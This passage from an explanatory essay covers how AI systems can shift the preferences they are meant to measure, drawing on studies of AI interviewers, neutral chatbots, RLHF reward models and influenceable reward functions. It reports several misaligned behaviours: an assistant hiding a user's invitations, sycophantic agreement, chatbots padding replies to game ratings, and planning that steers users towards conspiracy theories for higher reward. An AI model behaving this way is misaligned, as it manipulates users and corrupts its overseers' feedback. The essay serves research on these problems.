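As a remedy, researchers can describe possible changes to volunteers beforehand, record which ones they would welcome, and accept a change only if the volunteers approve of it both before and after the trial. This would catch the hidden invitations, since the volunteer would have objected at the start.

It would also rule out some changes for the better. Consider a man who despises immigrants and says before the trial that he never wants to think otherwise. The assistant suggests a local football team and tells him truthfully who plays in it. He goes along for the football, makes friends with several immigrants, and ends up ashamed of his old views. His answers follow the same pattern as the volunteer's:

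| Change | Earlier self | Later self |
|---|---|---|
| A man learns Spanish and comes to love it | Approves | Approves |
| A woman watches more videos and resents it | Objects | Objects |
| A woman prefers the screen after the assistant hid her invitations | Objects | Approves |
| A man stops despising immigrants | Objects | Approves |

A stricter test, by the AI researcher Micah Carroll and co-authors, makes this worse. It accepts a system's behaviour only if that behaviour is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences under consideration. Doing nothing always passes, and Kanwal and Tran, who discuss the test, think it would often favour doing nothing. The test would protect the man's contempt just as well as the woman's friendships.

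Sometimes the earlier self objects only because she lacks information. Someone who has never heard jazz may see no point in learning to like it. Researchers can reduce this problem by letting people read about a change, or talk to others who have been through it, before asking whether they would want it. The man might still refuse, because he already knows a lot about football.

### Looking at how the change came about

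The assistant hid options from the woman, but it told the man the truth and left him free to stay at home. Many accounts of autonomy make this kind of difference central. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the view that someone whose education left her unable to question her own attitudes would be under the control of her "programmers".

A change in what someone wants isn't suspect just because an outside influence caused it. *Autonomy, ethical*, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that everyone's desires owe a great deal to society and culture, so nobody would be autonomous if people had to be the ultimate source of their values. The entry instead bases autonomy on whether people can assess those values critically, but warns that manipulation can interfere with this ability too.

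Researchers therefore need to decide in advance which methods they will count against a system. Making false statements and hiding options are reasonable candidates. Kanwal and Tran suggest a system should at least not make people more mistaken about facts that affect what they want. For example, the woman may wrongly believe her friends stopped inviting her. Researchers can show her the invitations and ask again which evenings she prefers. If she changes her answer, her endorsement was based on a mistake.

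If she doesn't, the objection applies again. She may look at the invitations and say she is glad the assistant hid them, but she would be judging by standards the assistant gave her. The record of what the assistant did doesn't depend on her standards, though, so a company that had ruled out hiding invitations could still conclude that the assistant broke its rules.

The method and the result can also deserve opposite judgments. If the assistant had lied to get the man to the football ground, the man might have become a better person in a way that most people would condemn. We can't determine by measurement how much the lie should count against the outcome.

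### Comparing with people the system never reached

People who have never used the assistant can judge by a standard it hasn't influenced. The company could show the same month of evenings to its users and to a random comparison group of these people, without saying who planned it. If 70% of users and 30% of the comparison group call it a good month, the assistant has probably changed how its users judge their evenings.

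That comparison doesn't show which group judges better. Users may no longer notice what they are missing, or they may have learned something about quiet evenings that the others haven't. If the comparison group's friends use the assistant, it may have influenced that group too.

Kanwal and Tran use a comparison of this kind to limit how far a system may shift people's preferences. At each point, they measure the gap between the preferences a person is expected to have with the system and those expected under a baseline, such as minimal intervention. They then cap both the gap at any one time and the sum of the gaps over time. For example, if the gap starts at zero and grows by one point a week for eight weeks, it reaches 8 and the weekly gaps sum to 36.

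They describe the first cap as a limit on speed, but their formula limits only the size of the gap. With a cap of 6 points, a sudden jump of 5 in the first week would pass, while a slow drift to 8 over eight weeks would fail. To limit speed, researchers would have to compare each week's gap with the previous week's.

A company that estimates the gap from group averages could also miss large changes. If the assistant moves half its users 20 points towards the screen and the other half 20 points towards their friends, the averages stay the same, so the company measures zero influence.

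Even a correct measure of distance doesn't distinguish a good change from a bad one. It would penalize the assistant for the man's new friendships as well as for the woman's lost ones. Kanwal and Tran accept that comparison with no intervention isn't enough when people's existing preferences involve discrimination, addiction or violence.

Researchers can learn a little more by asking the earlier self about methods as well as results. Before the trial, the man might refuse to become friendlier towards immigrants and still agree that an assistant may suggest things to do, as long as it tells the truth and hides nothing. He would then have accepted the method but not the result. If he rejected the method too, the company would have to defend the change on the grounds that contempt for immigrants is wrong, and say openly that this judgement is its own.

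## Letting an AI ask the questions

A company will learn more from a conversation than from a forced choice if it wants to know why its users prefer the screen, or whether they would accept how they came to prefer it. Trained interviewers are expensive, so researchers have started using AI instead, as Klingefjord and colleagues did for their values cards. An AI can interview thousands of people at once, but it can also influence their answers in ways that a printed question can't.

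Suppose the company has an AI interview each of its volunteers about free evenings, just before they choose between the screen and friends. The interview adds several things that the form lacks:

| What the AI adds | Example | How it could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A follow-up it has chosen | She mentions films, and it asks which ones she loves | She thinks of more reasons for the screen than for friends |
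| A new consideration | It asks whether going out is expensive | She gives weight to something she would not have thought of |
| Suggested wording | She says that parties are "a lot", and it offers "draining" | She adopts the stronger word and then answers to match it |
| A summary to approve | "So you mostly need quiet after work?" | She agrees because correcting it takes effort |
| A different audience | She is talking to a machine that belongs to the company | She admits to more viewing, or says what she thinks the company wants |

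If Zaller and Feldman are right that people answer from whatever considerations come to mind, the follow-ups and new considerations matter most, because they affect what comes to mind. The summary is a risk because people may agree with it even when it's wrong. Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, randomly assigned 1,800 people to text chatbots that asked for more detail and classified the answers during the survey. The chatbots wrongly put people in some categories, partly because respondents tended to agree with whatever the chatbot suggested.

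An AI can also resolve an ambiguous answer without asking what the person meant. *AI Telephone Surveying* (Leybzon, Tirumala and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the first round of a telephone trial, some people answered "liberal" when the options included "very liberal" and "somewhat liberal", and the AI recorded "somewhat liberal". Only after noticing the problem did the researchers change the system to ask which one people meant.

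The effect of feeling judged is harder to predict. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (Tirumala, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reviews years of research suggesting that people are more open about sensitive subjects when no human interviewer is involved. But it also cites a study in which more conversational chatbots led people to disclose more about themselves and to give slightly more socially desirable answers. Making an AI interviewer seem more human may bring back some of the embarrassment that using a machine was supposed to remove.

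### An experiment with a neutral "thinking partner"

Researchers usually try to prevent these problems by telling the AI to be neutral. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested whether that is enough. They gave 200 American adults three real dilemmas that people had posted on Reddit for advice, each of which set someone's own interests against those of other people. One person had to choose between a better job in another city and staying where his partner was happy. An 18-year-old wanted to become a personal trainer, while his stepfather wanted him to study law. A 23-year-old planned to move out of a home where he paid half the rent and looked after a younger sibling.

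Participants took the dilemmas one at a time, in varying orders. For each, they wrote at least 30 words of advice and then answered a questionnaire about their own values. Nobody used AI for the first or third dilemma. For the second, the researchers randomly assigned people to talk with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini (50 per model) before writing their advice. All three models were instructed to act as a thinking partner who helps the participant reason, and never to recommend an action, argue for a value or settle the question. The instructions named no values. Every conversation opened with the same message asking the AI for the main things to weigh. After that, people typed what they liked and could move on after five messages or ten minutes.

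The other 50 people read a fixed text of about 350 words on the same screen, under the same "thinking partner" label. The researchers made this text by combining the three models' restatements of what was already in the dilemma. This control group is the study's main strength, because everyone read something they knew was written by AI. A comparison with people who had seen no AI couldn't have separated the effect of talking to an AI from the effect of reading its summary.

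The questionnaire describes 57 people in a sentence or so each, and respondents rate how similar they are to each one, from 1 to 6. To stop participants from repeating ratings they remembered, the researchers divided the questionnaire into three forms of 19 descriptions each. They first tried the forms on 100 other people. Scores on different forms correlated at .79 on average, but some average scores differed between forms by as much as 0.37 points, about the size of the effect the study later found. These differences can't explain the effect, because each form appeared equally often in every group at every stage.

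The main outcome was personal focus. This is a person's average rating for values such as independence, pleasure and success, minus her average for values such as security, tradition and caring for others, after allowing for how highly she rates everything. To estimate the effect of a conversation, the researchers compared changes instead of final scores:

Effect = (*C*₂ − *C*₁) − (*R*₂ − *R*₁)

*C* is the average personal focus of a group that chatted, *R* is the average of the group that read the fixed text, and the numbers refer to the first and second dilemmas. Suppose one chat group goes from −0.40 to 0.10, while the readers go from −0.40 to −0.30. The estimated effect is the chatters' rise of 0.50 minus the readers' rise of 0.10, which is 0.40. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as practice with the questionnaire.

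The actual effects were 0.43 points for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini, or between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations. Rahman and colleagues note that earlier experiments that deliberately tried to change people's values had small to medium effects, about the same size as these. Most of the shift came from higher ratings for values such as success and status. People didn't report caring much less about others.

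After the third dilemma, which took about six minutes, the differences between the chat groups and the readers ranged from −0.06 to 0.08. The gap narrowed partly because the chatters moved back toward where they started, but roughly a third of the narrowing happened because the readers' personal focus kept rising.

Participants' opinions of the AI revealed little about who had been influenced. They rated how trustworthy, likeable and intelligent it was, how good its responses were, and whether they would use it again. Together, these ratings accounted for 7.5% of the variation in how far people moved, which could easily be chance. People who had only read the fixed text rated "their" AI almost as favourably.

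People's advice also picked up some of the AI's words. The researchers compared each person's advice with the AI's messages to that person and with its messages to someone else who had discussed the same dilemma with the same model. Of every 100 different content words in the advice, about five to seven more appeared in the AI's messages to that person than in its messages to the other. Few people copied whole phrases. People who borrowed more words didn't shift their values more, so the study doesn't show that borrowed wording caused the shift.

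### What the experiment leaves open

With 50 people per group, each effect has a margin of error of about 0.26 points either way, so the true effect of talking to Gemini could be anywhere from barely noticeable to well over half a point. All three model comparisons use the same 50 readers, so they aren't three independent confirmations of the result. If those readers happened to change unusually little at the second dilemma, all three estimated effects would be too large. The margin also applies to the final stage, where the study could have missed a lasting effect of 0.2 or 0.3 points.

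The people who chatted also spent about four minutes longer on the second dilemma, and they had to type replies while the others only read. Perhaps anyone who thinks about a dilemma for longer sees it more from the point of view of the person who has to decide. The models could also bring up other things, whereas the fixed text repeated what was in the dilemma. The experiment therefore shows the effect of the whole conversation, but not how much of it came from the exchange, the extra time or the extra ideas.

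Rahman and colleagues suggest that the models may have passed on a Western emphasis on personal interests, which other researchers have found in such models' writing. This explanation fits the direction of the shift, but the experiment didn't test it.

It is also unclear how well the result carries over to interviews about people's own lives. Participants had nothing at stake in the dilemmas. A volunteer who has spent thousands of evenings at home may be harder to sway on that subject, or she may get more involved in the conversation and be swayed more. The AI was also a thinking partner, which isn't quite the same as an interviewer. Every conversation began with a request for considerations, and a careful interviewer would leave those to the respondent. The experiment is good evidence that telling an AI to be neutral doesn't guarantee that people's answers will stay the same immediately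 afterwards, but much weaker evidence about an interviewer that only asks people to say more.

### Other neutral conversations

A larger experiment points the same way. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, asked 616 people in Britain to place themselves on a scale from 0 (feminism has not gone far enough) to 10 (it has gone too far). Some then discussed the subject aloud with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while a control group recorded a short statement of their own views. The researchers told some versions of the AI to hold one position or the other, gave one version no position, and told none of them to persuade.

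The version with no position still influenced people. Compared with the control group, those who talked to it moved 0.37 points towards the view that feminism had not gone far enough. The version whose position was that feminism had gone too far moved people about as much in the other direction (0.38 points), and the version with the opposite position moved them 0.96 points towards "not far enough".

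The transcripts suggest that this happened because the AI did two things that would be mistakes in an interview. In 73% of the conversations with no assigned position, it brought up facts, examples or arguments that the person hadn't mentioned. In almost all of them, it recast something the person had said. A different AI model classified the transcripts, and in a test its judgements matched human ones about 92% of the time.

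This control group is better than Rahman and colleagues' in that its members also had to put their views into words. But making a short recording doesn't require ten minutes of thought. People may also have guessed that an AI would approve of feminism and adjusted their answers, which would be a reporting effect. The study covered one topic and one model, which its developer has since retired.

Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, tested a chatbot told to discuss American defence spending in a balanced way. On an eight-point scale, support for more spending fell by an average of 0.25 points after the conversation. It fell by 0.44 among people who talked to a chatbot told to argue for cuts, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. The 0.25-point drop wasn't significant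 either after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran. Everyone in the study talked to a chatbot, so the results can't show whether people would have changed their answers anyway.

The most reassuring result is that people's average moral ratings stayed the same after they chatted with a chatbot that wasn't trying to persuade them. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 53 young adults in Hong Kong rated how immoral eight acts were, such as a manager promoting an unqualified relative. After each rating, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. For four of the acts, the chatbot tried to change their minds, and the changes were still there two weeks later. For the other four, it chatted neutrally, and the average rating was 5.40 both before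 and after.

But the neutral conversations were about subjects such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. They show that five minutes with a friendly chatbot needn't change how people judge a manager. An interview would be a neutral conversation about the manager, and they provide little evidence of whether that would change people's judgments.

| Study | Neutral conversation | Comparison | Change immediately afterwards |
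|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | What to weigh in a dilemma | People who read a fixed AI text | 0.31 to 0.43 points towards personal focus |
| Frantzi and colleagues | Feminism, aloud | People who recorded their own views | 0.37 points towards "not far enough" |
| Wise and colleagues | Defence spending | The same people's earlier answers | 0.25 points towards less spending, not significant |
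| Teng and colleagues | An unrelated subject | The same people's earlier answers | None |

The scales differ, so the sizes aren't comparable. The pattern fits the idea that a neutral conversation matters when it is about the subject of the question, but the four studies differ in too many other ways to establish this.

Rahman and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and co-authors, in which people wrote about a debated issue with an AI writing assistant that favoured one side. Their texts leaned towards that side, and so did the opinions they reported afterwards. In a 2026 follow-up, most people didn't notice the influence, and warning them didn't reduce it. An interactive assistant also changed opinions more than the same suggestions shown as fixed text. Because the suggestions were the same in both cases, this is more direct evidence that interaction itself matters than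 Rahman and colleagues' experiment provides. But the assistant was deliberately biased, so the finding may not apply to a neutral one.

### What AI interviews do well

Standard surveys can influence people too, and they leave a lot out. In *AI Conversational Interviewing*, Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026) had an AI interview people in Germany about migration for around ten minutes, by voice or by typing. They then completed a standard survey on the same topic, and a large majority said the interview had captured their views much better.

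The interviews contained things the survey missed. Supporters of two German parties, the SPD and the FDP, gave fairly similar answers on how far to restrict immigration. But social cohesion made up 19% of what SPD supporters talked about, compared with 9% for FDP supporters. This extra detail is an advantage for a company that wants to know why volunteers prefer the screen.

There are reasons to discount some of this enthusiasm. The researchers assigned 1,039 people to an interview but analysed only 571. They couldn't match the survey and interview records of about a quarter, and others dropped out, especially those who had to use voice. People who found the AI unbearable were unlikely to reach the questions about how well it had understood them. The survey always followed the interview, so people had already spent ten minutes explaining themselves and may have been tired of the subject.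 Many participants, particularly those who had typed their answers, said they would prefer the standard survey next time.

Leybzon and colleagues' telephone trial shows that an AI can also handle a long, structured questionnaire. In the second round, the AI called 104 members of an American survey panel, and 70 picked up. Of these, 29 hung up during the introduction, in which it said it was an AI. Another 11 stopped later and 30 finished, some after as many as 123 questions. When a human interviewer called back a few days later, most people said they were at least as comfortable with the AI as with a person. Several of the researchers work for the company that built the system, and the trial excluded panel members who had opted out of automated surveys. It also had no comparison group interviewed by humans, so it can't show whether people would have answered a human differently.

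Direct comparisons of AI and human interviewers have been small. A 2024 paper, which shares the title *AI Conversational Interviewing* with a later one, found that AI and human interviewers obtained answers of similar quality. In *Can AI interview?* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 41 people to chat with a human or an AI interviewer. *AInterviewer* (2026), which seems to describe the same experiment, reports no significant difference in how specific or relevant the answers were. The AI interviews produced more text in total because the AI took less time to write its questions. With about 20 people in each group, the margin of error is around 0.6 standard deviations, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in quality.

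Barari and colleagues' experiment was much larger, and their chatbots obtained more detailed and informative answers, though people enjoyed the survey slightly less. Relevant, detailed answers are useful but can still be wrong. A volunteer could give a long, specific account of why she loves quiet evenings only because the AI asked about the cost of going out. Wuttke and colleagues cite a study in which AI interviews helped to predict what individuals did six months later. That is evidence of predictive validity, which ratings of the conversation can't provide.

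### Why feeling understood does not show validity

When people say they felt understood, they are describing their experience of the conversation. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) asked participants how comfortable, clear and natural an AI interview had been. The paper is unusually explicit that these ratings support claims about those qualities, but not about the accuracy or completeness of what participants had told the AI.

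One reason to keep these apart is that an AI can make people feel understood by flattering them. Frantzi and colleagues classified the AI as sycophantic, meaning that it protected people's opinions from any real challenge, in 98% of the conversations where it had no assigned position. Across all the conversations, people who met this behaviour enjoyed the conversation more and felt that the AI agreed with them more. Sycophancy didn't predict how much their opinions changed, but so few conversations lacked it that the study could have missed an effect as large as the 0.37-point shift.

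The other reason is that an interview can change the views it is meant to record. Suppose the AI interviews 500 volunteers, leads 50 of them to switch from friends to the screen, and then summarises everyone's final view perfectly. All 500 could truthfully say that it captured their views, but the recorded share choosing the screen would be ten percentage points higher than without the interview. The 50 who switched might even be the most satisfied, because the AI helped them reach a conclusion.

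In Teng and colleagues' experiment, participants found the persuasive chatbot and the neutral one about equally likeable and convincing. Along with Rahman and colleagues' result, this suggests that asking about satisfaction at the end of an interview is a poor way to detect influence. Satisfaction is still worth measuring, because people who dislike an interview will drop out or give short answers.

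### Designing a study with an AI interviewer

The simplest precaution is to ask the main question before the interview and use the interview only to find out what the answer means. Rahman and colleagues recommend measuring people's priorities before they talk to the AI, separately from it, or again later. In the eight-week study, even an interview at the start could affect how volunteers spend the following weeks, so the company should hold its interviews after everyone has answered the final question.

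If the company wants to use answers that people give during or after an interview, it needs to measure what the interview does to them. It could randomly assign volunteers to five groups, all of whom then make the same choice. The results here are invented:

| What volunteers do first | Share who choose the screen |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 42% |
| Write about their evenings for ten minutes | 46% |
| Read the AI's side of another volunteer's interview for ten minutes | 50% |
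| Talk to the AI for ten minutes | 52% |
| Talk to a trained human interviewer for ten minutes, with the same list of topics | 47% |

Thinking about the subject seems to add four points, reading what the AI said four more, and talking to it another two. The reading group is a stricter version of Rahman and colleagues' fixed-text control, because the time and the AI's material are the same as in a real interview. The comparison with a human interviewer matters because any interview may change people's answers, and the company may only be deciding which kind to use. None of these figures is automatically correct, since volunteers who have thought for ten minutes may know what they want better than those who answered immediately.

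Detecting differences this small requires a lot of people. For a margin of error of four points on the difference between two groups, each group needs about 1,200 volunteers. If the company divided its 1,000 volunteers among all five groups, the margin would be almost ten points, and it would probably learn nothing. It should use fewer groups, such as those who write and those who talk to the AI.

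The timing of the question also matters. The shift in Rahman and colleagues' experiment was hard to detect after one more task, while the effect of deliberate persuasion in Teng and colleagues' experiment lasted at least two weeks. The company could ask a random half of each group immediately and the other half two weeks later, so that nobody answers twice. If it wants to know whether an earlier questionnaire changes the interview's effect, it also needs groups that skip the questionnaire, as in Solomon's design.

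The company should also check the transcripts, ideally with people who don't know how each volunteer answered:

- They can mark who first mentioned each consideration. If the AI introduced 300, and 200 of them favoured the screen, it wasn't neutral in practice.
- They can count follow-ups. An AI that asks "why?" after most answers in favour of friends, but accepts answers in favour of the screen, is putting pressure on one side.
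- They can compare what people said with what the AI recorded. This requires audio for spoken interviews, because Tirumala and colleagues report that live speech recognition gets about 11% of words wrong. Wuttke and colleagues kept no recordings, which protects privacy but rules out this check.
- They can test how readily people approve summaries by adding one harmless false statement to a random few, such as that the volunteer plays chess, and telling those volunteers afterwards.

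Choosing an AI from a different developer may not help much, since models from three developers moved people in the same direction in Rahman and colleagues' experiment. But the company should use the same model throughout a study, or it may mistake a difference between models for a change in its users. Wuttke and colleagues had planned their interviews around GPT-4o when OpenAI released GPT-5. In tests, the newer model went off topic and asked too many follow-up questions, so they kept GPT-4o.

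## Using ratings that also train the system

An AI interviewer may influence people's answers, but nobody has trained it to obtain a particular one. Developers often train chatbots, however, on people's ratings of their replies. These ratings measure what people like, and training also pushes the chatbot to raise them. Like any questionnaire, the rating screen can influence the ratings, and so can the chatbot.

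### How a choice becomes a score

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then ask people which of two replies to the same prompt they prefer, and use the choices to train a reward model, which gives any reply a numerical score. Finally, they have the language model write many replies and adjust it to produce more of the kind the reward model scores highly.

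Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, which is the Boltzmann model of choice with *β* set to 1. If two replies have scores *a* and *b*, then:

Probability of choosing the first reply = exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*))

Suppose the evening-planning assistant can suggest dinner with a friend, which scores 2.5, or a new television series, which scores 0.5. The formula gives a probability of 12.2 / (12.2 + 1.6), or 88%, that a rater will choose the dinner. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 102.5 and 100.5 would give the same probability. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If a rater picks the series, training moves the two scores closer together, by about seven times as much as it would move them apart if the rater picked the dinner.

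The formula treats disagreement between raters as a sign that two replies are close in value. If 60 of 100 raters choose the dinner, the best-fitting difference in value is ln(60/40), or about 0.4. The result is the same whether 60 people firmly want the dinner and 40 firmly want the series, or all 100 can hardly choose and lean slightly towards the dinner.

### Raters who defend a choice they didn't make

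*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether raters notice when the screen misreports their choice. Fifty people recruited online each picked the better reply from 20 pairs of chatbot replies. For 10 of the pairs, a new page then showed a single reply under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked them to explain why. On four of these pages, the reply shown was the one they had rejected.

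People objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. This is close to the 87% in the original experiment on choice blindness, which used photographs of faces. One rater had picked a reply that connected Lucifer with the planet Venus. The page then showed the other reply, which said that Lucifer was itself a planet, and the rater praised it as specific and accurate.

It's tempting to conclude that these people had no preference, but their explanations suggest otherwise. AI models sorted the explanations, and Wu checked the results by hand:

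| What the explanation referred to | Swaps |
|---|---|
| The swap itself | 18 (9%) |
| Something in the reply the person had chosen | 69 (34.5%) |
| Something in the reply the person had rejected | 42 (21%) |
| Nothing specific | 71 (35.5%) |

In 69 cases, people looking at the reply they had rejected described merits of the one they had chosen. They presumably had reasons for their choice and remembered some of them. The other undetected swaps are harder to interpret. To notice a swap, people had to remember the wording of a reply that was no longer on the screen, and some may have trusted the page more than their memory. Someone who missed a swap might still choose the same reply every time.

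To find out whether raters have a preference, researchers would have to show them the same pairs again and measure how often their choices flip, which Wu leaves for future work. The 91% isn't an error rate for ordinary ratings either, because a normal rating screen records the first click without swapping anything. But Wu cites studies in which people who had accepted a swapped choice later favoured it, so if a screen shows people their earlier choices, a display error could change the ratings that follow.

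### How many wrong labels a reward model can absorb

Wrong labels can get into training data without anyone noticing. Wu describes a bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of scored replies. When its users corrected the scores, the preferred reply changed in nearly half of the examples.

To measure how much wrong labels harm reward models, Wu randomly reversed some of the labels in 160,800 comparisons published by the AI company Anthropic and trained reward models on the result. Wu defined the strength of the reward signal as the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected replies. Reversing 16.3% of the labels halved this gap in a small reward model, while a larger one required 32.6%. Accuracy, which is how often the reply that people preferred gets the higher score, changed little. In the small model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels reversed and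 by 4.5 points with 30% reversed.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, label errors can shrink the gap between two scores without changing accuracy. If 80% of raters prefer the dinner, the gap is ln(80/20), or 1.39. If a bug reverses one label in five, the recorded share falls to 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) and the gap to 0.75. The gap has almost halved, but the dinner still scores higher, so accuracy on this pair is unchanged. A halved signal is therefore less alarming than it sounds, since training would still push the assistant towards the dinner.

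More worryingly, a company that watches only its reward model's scores could think its chatbot is improving even when the labels are bad. Wu had a language model write 64 replies to each of 200 prompts, had each damaged reward model pick the reply it scored highest, and judged the picks with an undamaged reward model. When Wu had reversed half of the labels, which leaves only noise, the picks were no better than random ones. But the damaged model's own scores for its picks kept rising as it had more replies to choose from.

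Wu also found that reversing the 30% of comparisons with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it largely intact. Raters probably find close comparisons hardest. But the test exaggerates the harm that indecision would do, because Wu reversed every one of these labels, whereas a rater who can't decide will guess and be right about half the time.

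### Deciding what to do with inconsistent ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four kinds because they think each needs a different remedy. Their examples come from people who rated an identical exchange more than once:

| Kind of rating | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No real attitude | A greeting scored 10, 50 and 100 | Leave it out or give it less weight |
| Preference constructed on the spot | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
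| Measurement artefact | A reply that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference, not yet firm | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person, scored 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 such cases and put 25 in the first group, 14 in the second, 4 in the third and 1 in the last. They had selected only cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points, which would rarely include a person with a firm preference, so the result doesn't show that more than half of all ratings reflect no attitude. They also sorted the cases partly by subject, assuming that nobody has a real preference about a routine greeting. Their finding that every inconsistent rating of generic content reflected no attitude is therefore nearly true by definition.

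Removing inconsistent raters can cause problems. In a second dataset, 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI would be. One scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of the requests, because inconsistent raters tended to judge requests less harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues see this as evidence that inconsistency biases the totals, but they leave open whether filtering produces better reward models. The filter may also have favoured severe raters over people who used the whole scale, since a rater who gives almost everything 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

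### Training raters to fit the algorithm

Some researchers try to make raters more consistent before they start rating. An algorithm that learns from comparisons has to assume a rule for how people choose based on what they value. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, 2025) tested whether they could get people to follow the assumed rule without changing what they value.

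Their participants compared short clips of a vehicle on a map. Each move cost one point, each coin earned one, and reaching the goal earned 50 and ended the game. Suppose the vehicle starts ten moves from the goal. In clip A, it makes three moves away from the goal and collects two coins, for a total of −1. In clip B, it makes three moves towards the goal, for a total of −3. A rater who adds up the points within each clip will choose A, but one who judges the quality of the decisions will choose B, because the vehicle in B can still finish with 40 points and the one in A with only 36. If the algorithm assumes that raters add up the points when they are judging the decisions, it may learn the wrong values for coins and goals.

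The researchers tried to move people towards one rule or the other in several ways:

| What they changed | People per group | Whether answers fit the intended rule better |
|---|---|---|
| Showed the relevant numbers beside each clip | 39–43 | Yes, for both rules |
| Taught people to work out the numbers | 10 | Yes, for both rules |
| Taught them on one game and tested them on another | 10 | Only for adding up points |
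| Reworded the question | 9 | Clearly only for adding up points |

The researchers changed the question only slightly, asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" or which reflected "better decision-making" instead of which path people preferred. With so few people in each group, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect of the second wording.

Answers can fit a rule better without being a better measurement. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues could check this because they had taught everyone the true point values and could see whether the values learned from people's answers led to good driving, which they usually did. But when the researchers taught people to add up points, the answers fitted the rule much better, yet the learned values led to comparatively poor driving. The researchers attribute this to limits on what can be learned from answers that follow that rule.

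A company that studies free evenings has no list of true values to check its ratings against. Suppose it tells raters to pick the suggestion that a user is most likely to accept tonight, and agreement among raters rises from 65% to 90%. The instruction has made a vague question clearer if the company wants to forecast what users will accept, but if it wants to know which evenings are good for them, it has taught its raters to answer a different question consistently. The company could test the training by comparing how well trained and untrained raters predict an outcome that the instructions don't mention, such as how many evenings users later regret. If the trained raters predict it better, the training has improved the measurement.

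### What people say matters and what they reward

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalyses the 2023 study whose participants the PRISM-X researchers later invited back. In the 2023 study, 1,396 people said how much they cared about qualities such as accuracy, creativity and safety in an AI's replies. They then rated 29,347 replies from 21 AI models on a scale from 1 to 100. Each person rated up to four replies to the same message, so Chen and colleagues could compare replies while holding the person and topic constant.

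Whether people rewarded the qualities they said they cared about depended on how the researchers measured those qualities. They first used features of the text. For example, they measured accuracy by counting numbers and capitalised words, on the theory that factual replies contain more of them. People who gave a quality a higher priority didn't reward these features any more than other people did. They then used other participants' opinions of the model that had written the reply. By that measure, a one standard deviation increase in a person's priority for a quality increased their reward for it by an average of 0.85 points.

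Counts of numbers and capitalised words were almost unrelated to whether people found a reply factual. If the researchers had used only text features like these, they might have concluded that people don't know what they want, when the problem was mostly the features. The second measure has a weakness too, because models that people considered good at one thing tended to seem good at everything. To check for this, Chen and colleagues matched each priority with opinions about a different quality, and the link between priorities and opinions disappeared. This is good evidence of discriminant validity, though the effect is small.

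Ratings were most strongly linked to length, which the survey hadn't asked about. Among replies to the same message, one that was a standard deviation longer got 5.6 more points. Lists and headings added about two points, and refusals took away about two. People may like length itself, or longer replies may contain more of what they need, and the study can't separate the two. But a reward model trained on such ratings could learn to favor longer replies, and a chatbot could then raise its score with padding. Wu found that even a reward model trained on random labels tended to rank longer replies higher.

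The company would probably learn more by asking users a concrete question, such as how many suggestions they want each evening, than by asking how much they value simplicity. People who had asked for shorter replies in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings, but their priorities among the seven general qualities didn't predict this.

### When an action changes the person who judges it

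A chatbot that pads its replies exploits a fault in the ratings without changing the rater. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when a system can change the rater too. The standard mathematics uses a fixed reward function to give each action a value. The paper instead uses a reward function that depends on the person's current preferences, beliefs and feelings. The system's actions can change these, and therefore change the function used to evaluate those actions.

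Suppose a volunteer would rate a week of evenings with friends at 6 out of 10 and a week of films at 3. A week of films would change her tastes, and she would then rate films at 10 and friends at 2. The assistant plans two weeks:

| How the company scores the two weeks | Friends both weeks | Films both weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Each week by her tastes when it begins | 6 + 6 = 12 | 3 + 10 = 13 |
| Both weeks by her original tastes | 6 + 6 = 12 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
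| Both weeks by her tastes at the end | 6 + 6 = 12 | 10 + 10 = 20 |

If the company trains the assistant to maximise the first total, the best plan is to show her films. The assistant loses three points in the first week and gains four in the second, although nobody told it to change her. If the company counted only one week at a time, the best plan would be to see friends.

In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a man called Bob would rate being shown conspiracy theories at −100 before he believes in them and at +100 afterwards. Influencing him makes no net difference to the total reward after two rounds and increases it from the third. They also prove that, for a fairly broad class of cases, influence is the best strategy over a long enough period if it leads to higher average rewards than leaving the person alone.

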